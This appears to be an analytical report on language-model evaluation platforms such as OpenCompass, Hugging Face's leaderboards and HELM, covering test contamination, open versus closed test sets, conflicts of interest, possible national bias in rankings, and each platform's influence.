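- Developers who want to enter a model apply by email by the 25th of the month.
- Results are public by default.
- Only open models and commercial models with a publicly available API (a connection through which other software can use the model) are eligible. Internal development versions are not.
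- The test set takes in new material, including real users' questions from CompassArena (OpenCompass's site for comparing models), recent programming contest problems and difficult academic questions.

The ban on internal versions is useful because a company could otherwise test ten unreleased variants and launch the one that scored highest on CompassBench. Buying access through public channels, including resellers such as SiliconFlow, also makes it harder for a company to supply a special version for the test. The rule on publication is weaker because "by default" allows exceptions, and OpenCompass does not specify in the notice when it would grant one.

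The notice includes a few questions with the models' answers. One asks for the probability that five cards from an ordinary pack show more different suits than different ranks. A reader can confirm the reference answer, 223/8330, by counting the hands that qualify, which number 69,576 out of a possible 2,598,960. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview got this right in the reply shown, while Ring-1T counted some hands twice and reached 79/1190. Outsiders cannot check the answers to the questions that OpenCompass keeps private in the same way.

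### Should test questions be public?

Outsiders can check public questions, but these also end up in training data. A closed test set, in which the organiser keeps the questions or answers private, is harder to train on but requires outsiders to trust the organiser.

The best argument for openness is that organisers make mistakes. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its leaderboard had rejected some correct answers to hard mathematics problems because of their formatting. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the company re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face corrected this fault itself, but outside users noticed the strange MMLU scores in 2023, and they would have had much less evidence if the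 test had been closed.

The best argument for closed tests is that contamination can be just as damaging. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It gets the memorised fifth right and 70% of the rest, so its score is

20% + 0.70 × 80% = 76%

Those six extra points are about twice the gap between first and fifth place in the academic ranking that *OpenCompass* prints.

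There is evidence that this happens on a large scale. *LLMEval-Fair* (2026), a 30-month study of nearly 60 leading models, found contamination problems that fixed public tests could not detect. When the Open LLM Leaderboard switched to new benchmarks in 2024, some models rose or fell by up to 50 places. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201* gives contamination, or training too closely to the old tests, as the most likely reason. But the new benchmarks also tested different abilities, so some models would have moved anyway.

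Keeping questions private does not fully protect them. To test a commercial model, OpenCompass has to send the questions to a server controlled by the model's developer or a reseller, who could in principle keep them, though without the official answers. New questions are therefore a better protection than secrecy alone. But because CompassBench's questions partly change from quarter to quarter, a two-point rise in a score may only mean that the newer questions were easier.

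A sensible compromise would be to keep questions private while a ranking uses them and publish them afterwards, together with the models' answers. Outsiders could then audit old rankings without seeing the questions in the current one. The January 2026 rules include no commitment to do this.

### Conflicts of interest

Shanghai AI Laboratory ranks models that compete with its own Intern models. OpenCompass is also a tool for working on the Intern models. Its documentation has a tutorial on evaluating Intern-S1, and the software can run models with LMDeploy, a program from the laboratory's InternLM project.

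The laboratory's own Intern models are not among the 52 models in the table in *OpenCompass* or the 16 new entrants that 司南 named in January 2026. Neither document explains the omission, so it may be a deliberate policy or just the choice of models for those two lists. By leaving out its own models, the laboratory avoids the most obvious form of favouritism, but it still chooses the tests it uses to judge its competitors, and readers cannot see how its own models would have ranked.

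BAAI is in a similar position, since it runs FlagEval and has built models of its own, including the Aquila language models.

Western and academic projects have conflicts of interest too. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX-20B, which benefited from the harness's early MMLU scoring rule, while the LLaMA models lost points. There is no sign that anyone chose the rule for that reason. Hugging Face trains its own small models, such as SmolLM. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of the institutions behind C-Eval, helped build GLM-130B, which appeared in C-Eval's first results.

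HELM's Arabic leaderboard is the clearest Western case of a company helping to produce a ranking that includes its own model. Stanford's team produced it with Arabic.AI, the company behind LLM-X. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, reports that LLM-X had the highest average score and came first on six of the seven benchmarks. The best open model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, averaged 0.786.

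One rule may have helped LLM-X on HELM Arabic. The team switched off "thinking", the extended reasoning that some models do before they answer, and excluded models where this wasn't possible. The rule made the comparison fairer for the remaining models but also removed some possible rivals, so first place means first among models answering without extended reasoning.

The software also had a bug that left the passage out of some reading comprehension questions. This affected two benchmarks, including MadinahQA, on which LLM-X had come first. On 3 June 2026 the team published a correction and said that some scores had changed slightly.

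HELM Arabic publishes all requests and responses, so a sceptical reader can examine the questions on which LLM-X outscored other models. This is a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality. However, HELM does not publish the model's training data, so readers cannot check whether Arabic.AI trained it on similar questions.

Within OpenCompass, too, whether outsiders can re-run the tests matters more than nationality. If the laboratory treated a competitor unfairly in the academic ranking, an outsider could re-run the tests and find a different score. Outsiders can't do this for the official ranking, so the competitor could only object.

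### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

In a post on 14 March 2025 about the retirement of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw argued that many leaderboards with different maintainers would be more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". The user recommended several replacements, including OpenCompass's ranking of models that read images. They did not explain why the leaderboard was retired then, but the burden on one organiser was part of their case for change.

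One user replied angrily that independent developers had lost the only place where they could compare their models with everyone else's. The user proposed changing the tests every few months, which would have dealt with contamination, and perhaps charging for large models to cover their higher running costs. The suggested replacements were less useful to a hobbyist with a modified 7-billion-parameter model, since they mostly served particular purposes or covered well-known models.

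On 4 February 2026 Hugging Face launched a different system, described in its *Community Evals* (2026). Hugging Face no longer runs every test itself. The maker of a benchmark adds a file that specifies how to run it, and scores are stored with each model. The benchmark's page collects these scores into a leaderboard.

If a developer reports 85% on MMLU-Pro and another user gets only 80%, the user can propose adding the second score through a pull request, a public request to change a project's files. The score appears with a "community" label without waiting for the developer's approval, and it can link to a paper or to the evaluation logs. A "verified" badge marks results that can be reproduced. The site keeps a history of changes.

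The system has two weaknesses as a check on developers. Developers can close requests and hide results for their own models, so the 80% may be hidden. The scores also come from many people, whereas the old leaderboard ran every model in the same way. The common specification should reduce differences, but small changes in set-up can matter a lot, as the previous section showed.

Hugging Face still decides which benchmarks take part. It started with a shortlist of four, and MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were available at launch. The company acknowledged that the system would not stop developers from training on test questions and that closed tests were still needed.

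### HELM in maintenance mode, and the rest

Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in effect since 1 June 2026, volunteers maintain the software when they have time. The existing leaderboards stay online but will receive no new evaluations, and the software will receive no new features. The maintainers have also stopped supporting research collaborations because they lack time.

Outsiders can still contribute fixes to HELM, as well as models and tests that are widely used, peer-reviewed or of significant interest to a particular community. These additions go into the software, not the official rankings. Anyone may also make a separate version of HELM under the Apache 2.0 licence if they credit the original and do not claim Stanford's endorsement.

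HELM's rankings were already ageing, as its main tables for general ability and safety, HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety, had their latest releases on 24 November 2025. The software will probably last longer, but parts of it may fail as companies withdraw models or change how programs connect to them. Enterprise DNA, a software directory that was tracking HELM into November 2026, found no release in the 90 days before its check and a median wait of 52.3 days for a first reply to a reported problem.

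HELM's policy advises users who need active support to consider another open-source framework. Enterprise DNA lists lm-evaluation-harness and OpenAI Evals among the alternatives. EleutherAI is actively developing the harness. It reorganised the commands and made the basic installation smaller in December 2025, then released version 0.4.12 on 11 May 2026.

It is less clear whether FlagEval's rankings are up to date. In April 2025 BAAI planned nightly test runs and quarterly community challenges for 2025 and 2026. Its release of FlagSafe in May 2026 shows only that it is still working on evaluation.

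C-Eval and CMMLU depend less on continued support, because anyone with a copy of the questions can keep using them. Scoring against C-Eval's withheld answers, however, requires someone to keep the scoring website running. The questions in both sets have been public since 2023, so developers have had more than three years to train on them, deliberately or by accident.

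## How much influence do they have in China and abroad?

A platform can be influential when engineers use its software, developers report scores on its tests as they release a model, or companies, journalists or investors cite its rankings. It may have only some of these kinds of influence. The lm-evaluation-harness, for example, has many users but no ranking.

Each sign of influence also has limits. User counts don't show what people did with the software. A score in a developer's report shows that the developer expected readers to care about that test, but developers choose which scores to publish. A press release about a ranking shows that a high rank is good publicity, but not that any customer acted on it.

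### Use of the software

The easiest figures to compare come from GitHub, where all three harnesses publish their code. Users can star a project to bookmark it, or fork it to make a copy they can modify.

| Software | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 14,500 (22 November 2026) | 3,800 (22 November 2026) |
| OpenCompass | 7,600 (21 November 2026) | 939 (21 November 2026) |
| HELM | 2,811 (about 1 June 2026) | 327 (early September 2025) |

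The harness figures are from Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, and the OpenCompass figures are from Trendshift's *open-compass/opencompass*. HELM's latest star count is from Enterprise DNA, and its fork count is from Ecosyste.ms' *helm*.

lm-evaluation-harness has nearly twice as many stars as OpenCompass, but it has been on GitHub almost three years longer, since August 2020. Both have averaged a little over 2,000 new stars a year over their lifetimes, but the harness is now growing faster. Star History shows it gaining 55 stars a week, while OpenCompass gained 153 in the 61 days to 21 November, or about 18 a week.

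HELM is well behind both. In early September 2025 it had 2,433 stars, while Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval* listed 9,961 for the harness. HELM's star count grew about 16% over the following nine months, and the harness's grew about 46% over nearly 15 months.

Stars partly reflect how famous a project's maker is. OpenAI's Evals, another evaluation framework, has 19,800 stars, more than any of these three, but fewer forks than the harness. Forks are probably the better sign of practical use, since people seldom copy code they don't intend to run or change. The harness has four times as many forks as OpenCompass.

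Download counts suggest an even larger gap, though the available figures come from different years:

- OpenCompass had 3,033 downloads in a month from PyPI, the main public store of Python software, as Ecosyste.ms recorded on 31 October 2026.
- HELM had 2,324 in a month in early September 2025.
- The harness had 53,323 in a single week, according to Cloudsmith's *lm-eval*, an undated page that appears to be from 2024.

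The harness therefore had about 17 times as many downloads in one week as OpenCompass had in a month two years later. It didn't necessarily have 17 times as many users, because companies often reinstall packages automatically whenever their code changes, and each installation can count as a download.

The PyPI figure also misses some use of OpenCompass. Users can install the latest version straight from GitHub, and many people in China download Python software from local mirrors, whose downloads PyPI does not count. The makers of Eval-Scope, an evaluation tool that works with Alibaba's ModelScope software, also adapted the OpenCompass code and distribute it as ms-opencompass. ClickHouse's *ms-opencompass* lists about 3,400 downloads of this version in a month and 34,000 in total. The page is undated, but adding its monthly figure to OpenCompass's would roughly double the count, which would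 still be far below the harness's.

Code contributions show who cares enough about a project to improve it. By May 2025, 292 people had contributed to lm-evaluation-harness, 158 of them within the previous year. Some used email addresses from Intel, IBM, Meta, Red Hat, Cohere and Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenCompass had 209 contributors by October 2026, 63 of them active in the previous year. HELM had 128 by about the middle of 2025. The chipmaker NVIDIA distributes its own version of HELM, but it gets only 76 downloads a month.

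OpenCompass's users have opened 692 issues (bug reports, questions and requests) on GitHub since 2023, but only 27 of these in the year to October 2026. Development has not slowed as much, with 254 changes to the code in that year. The number of new issues may have dropped because fewer outsiders use the software, because it has fewer faults, or because people now ask their questions in the project's WeChat and Discord groups.

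None of these totals separates Chinese users from foreign ones. OpenCompass is clearly trying to reach both. In September 2026 it reorganised its documentation in Chinese and English and updated its recommended settings for leading companies' models. It has also had some recognition abroad. EMNLP, an international conference on language technology, accepted AgentCompass for its 2026 demonstration track.

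OpenCompass also announces on its PyPI page that Meta AI has recommended it, and refers readers to Meta's "Get Started" guide for Llama. A recommendation from an American developer would be a good sign of influence abroad, but the announcement is undated and comes from OpenCompass, which benefits from it. A mention in a guide for Llama users also wouldn't show that Meta uses OpenCompass for its own testing.

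### Scores in developers' reports

The influence of C-Eval and CMMLU depends heavily on developers reporting scores on them. When a Chinese developer reports a C-Eval score, readers can compare the new model with earlier Chinese models. Developers of later models may then report C-Eval scores so that their models can be compared too.

Clémentine Fourrier, lead maintainer of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, told Latent Space in 2024 that two Hugging Face researchers, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, had chosen its tests by looking at the scores in the major papers of the time. They included MMLU and ARC because both appeared repeatedly. Developers who wanted to rank higher then had another reason to work on those tests and report the results.

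A benchmark can stay popular after it has stopped being useful. In mid-2024, leading laboratories were still advertising their models with MMLU and HumanEval scores, although most models' scores were levelling off at around 90%.

C-Eval has reached a similar point, with several models above 90%. Its size means that chance is not the main problem. For a model that answers 90% of C-Eval's 12,342 test questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in its score) is

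√(0.90 × 0.10 / 12,342) = 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points

Two equally good models would therefore rarely score a full point apart by chance, but memorised questions or a different scoring method could easily produce a gap of that size. A model that scores 92% handles Chinese exam questions well, but its score is poor evidence that it handles them better than a model that scores 91%.

Counting the tests that developers quote would also underestimate the software's influence, because a developer can run C-Eval with OpenCompass, the harness or private code, and the published score looks the same. OpenCompass distributes ready-made settings for the DeepSeek-R1 models and for Shanghai AI Laboratory's own Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro. These settings make it easier to repeat some developers' tests, so the software is useful even to people who never look at its rankings.

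### Rankings as publicity

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, announced in English that its SenseNova-V6.5 Pro had come first on OpenCompass's academic leaderboard for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The model scored 82.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. SenseTime concluded that SenseNova V6.5 was among the most powerful multimodal models in the world, and called the leaderboard an important reference for the industry. The announcement is undated but must have come after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

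SenseTime evidently thought that first place on OpenCompass would impress readers outside China, at least when the models it beat included Google's and OpenAI's. The text of its announcement gives no scores for those two rivals, so readers can't tell from it how large the lead was. The announcement also links to a live table, where a newer model can take first place at any time.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the result. The leaderboard uses a method called CircularEval, which repeats a multiple-choice question with the options in a different order each time and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses at random among four options, in four different orders, has a chance of

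(1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

of getting credit, compared with 25% on a question asked once. CircularEval does nothing about contamination, however, and the leaderboard uses public test sets.

OpenCompass seems better known abroad for ranking multimodal models than for ranking text models. On Hugging Face, the number beside each OpenCompass leaderboard is apparently how many users have liked it. It is 734 for the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images and text, and 6 for the Compass Academic Leaderboard, which ranks text models. When Hugging Face retired its own ranking in 2025, the post about the closure recommended OpenCompass's image ranking as one of the replacements.

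The Open LLM Leaderboard was used much more widely. By mid-2024 it had attracted more than 2 million visitors and had 300,000 active community members, and users had submitted most of the roughly 7,400 models in its first version. It began as an internal project at Hugging Face and became a public service within about a month and a half because so many people wanted to use it.

Fourrier told Latent Space that start-ups occasionally wrote to thank the team, saying that a high rank had helped them raise a funding round. The start-ups may not know why their investors backed them, and Fourrier was describing her own project. Still, this is better evidence of influence than a count of visitors, because it links the ranking to investors' decisions. The prospect of funding also helps explain why developers were tempted to train on the test questions.

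### Do the rankings favour models from their own country?

The top-ranked models don't suggest that Chinese and Western platforms favour models from their own region. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview came first of 26 models in OpenCompass's official ranking in January 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led Hugging Face's new leaderboard in 2024.

But two winners can't show whether the rankings are biased, because a bias may be too small to change who comes first. If a foreign model is 5 points better than its closest Chinese rival, and the choice of tests gives every Chinese model 3 extra points, the foreign model still wins by 2 points. Foreign models further down the table, however, can fall below Chinese models that they should have beaten.

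Another weakness of the Hugging Face case is that the leaderboard accepted only openly available models, so Qwen2-72B did not have to beat the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its success shows that a Chinese model could win there, but not whether Chinese and American models of equal quality would have scored the same.

Lower places in the OpenCompass ranking don't show much about whether the tests favor Chinese models either. 司南 reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max were all in the top ten, with models from iFlytek and Tencent close behind. But 12 of the 16 models new to the ranking were Chinese, so several would probably have reached the top ten even if the tests treated every country's models alike.

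OpenCompass's (司南) weights are more questionable than its list of winners, because it gives tool use double weight, which can favour the leading Chinese models. It found that these models had caught up with the best in the world at using tools accurately, and that GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max beat GPT-5.2 on several measures of tool use.

This choice makes sense because agents depend on tools and 司南 presents the ranking as marking the start of the "agent era". The doubled weight for mathematics may also help foreign models. Even so, a ranking could favour models from its own country through its weights, without anyone altering a score.

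A proper test would take the same Chinese and foreign models, run them on a Chinese and a Western platform at about the same time, and compare the gaps:

relative advantage = (C₁ − F₁) − (C₂ − F₂)

Here C₁ and F₁ are the average scores of the Chinese and foreign models on the Chinese platform, and C₂ and F₂ are their averages on the Western one. If the Chinese models averaged 77 and the foreign ones 76 on the Chinese platform, but 75 and 78 on the Western platform, the relative advantage would be (77 − 76) − (75 − 78) = 4 points.

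Those 4 points could still have more than one explanation. The Chinese platform might include more questions in Chinese or about China, as C-Eval and CMMLU do on purpose, and Chinese models might be better at them. A researcher could check this by repeating the calculation with only mathematics questions, translated into both languages. If the advantage disappeared, the cause would probably be the subject matter or the language. If it remained, the researcher would need to examine the scoring rules, the settings and the services that supplied the models. The calculation also can't show which platform is more accurate, because the Western one might be biased against Chinese models.

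### Chinese users and foreign arenas

A ranking based on human votes can differ between countries even when the organisers treat all models alike. This may be one reason why Zheng and colleagues' results from FlagEval-Arena, which has a mainly Chinese audience, differed from LM Arena's.

Fourrier called arenas "sociological experiments" because they reveal what users like but don't always show what a model can do. She cited Anthropic research showing that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches their views, and that they sometimes choose a convincing, flattering answer over a correct one. If Chinese and American users hold different views, they may well prefer different models for that reason alone.

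Disagreement between the two arenas therefore doesn't prove that either is biased or wrong. FlagEval-Arena's audience is closer to the customers of a company that serves mostly Chinese users, while LM Arena would be more relevant to a company selling in English-speaking countries.

LM Arena has become a standard point of comparison. Zheng and colleagues introduced their own site by contrasting it with LM Arena, and Latent Space recommended LM Arena as an informative source in 2024. The French government has also adopted the format, creating an open-source arena called ComparIA. Meanwhile, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM's rankings no longer cover new models.

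Readers who turn to arenas instead are less able to check the results. Fourrier objected that outsiders can't repeat the votes because they don't know who voted on which answers or what each model's output was at the time.
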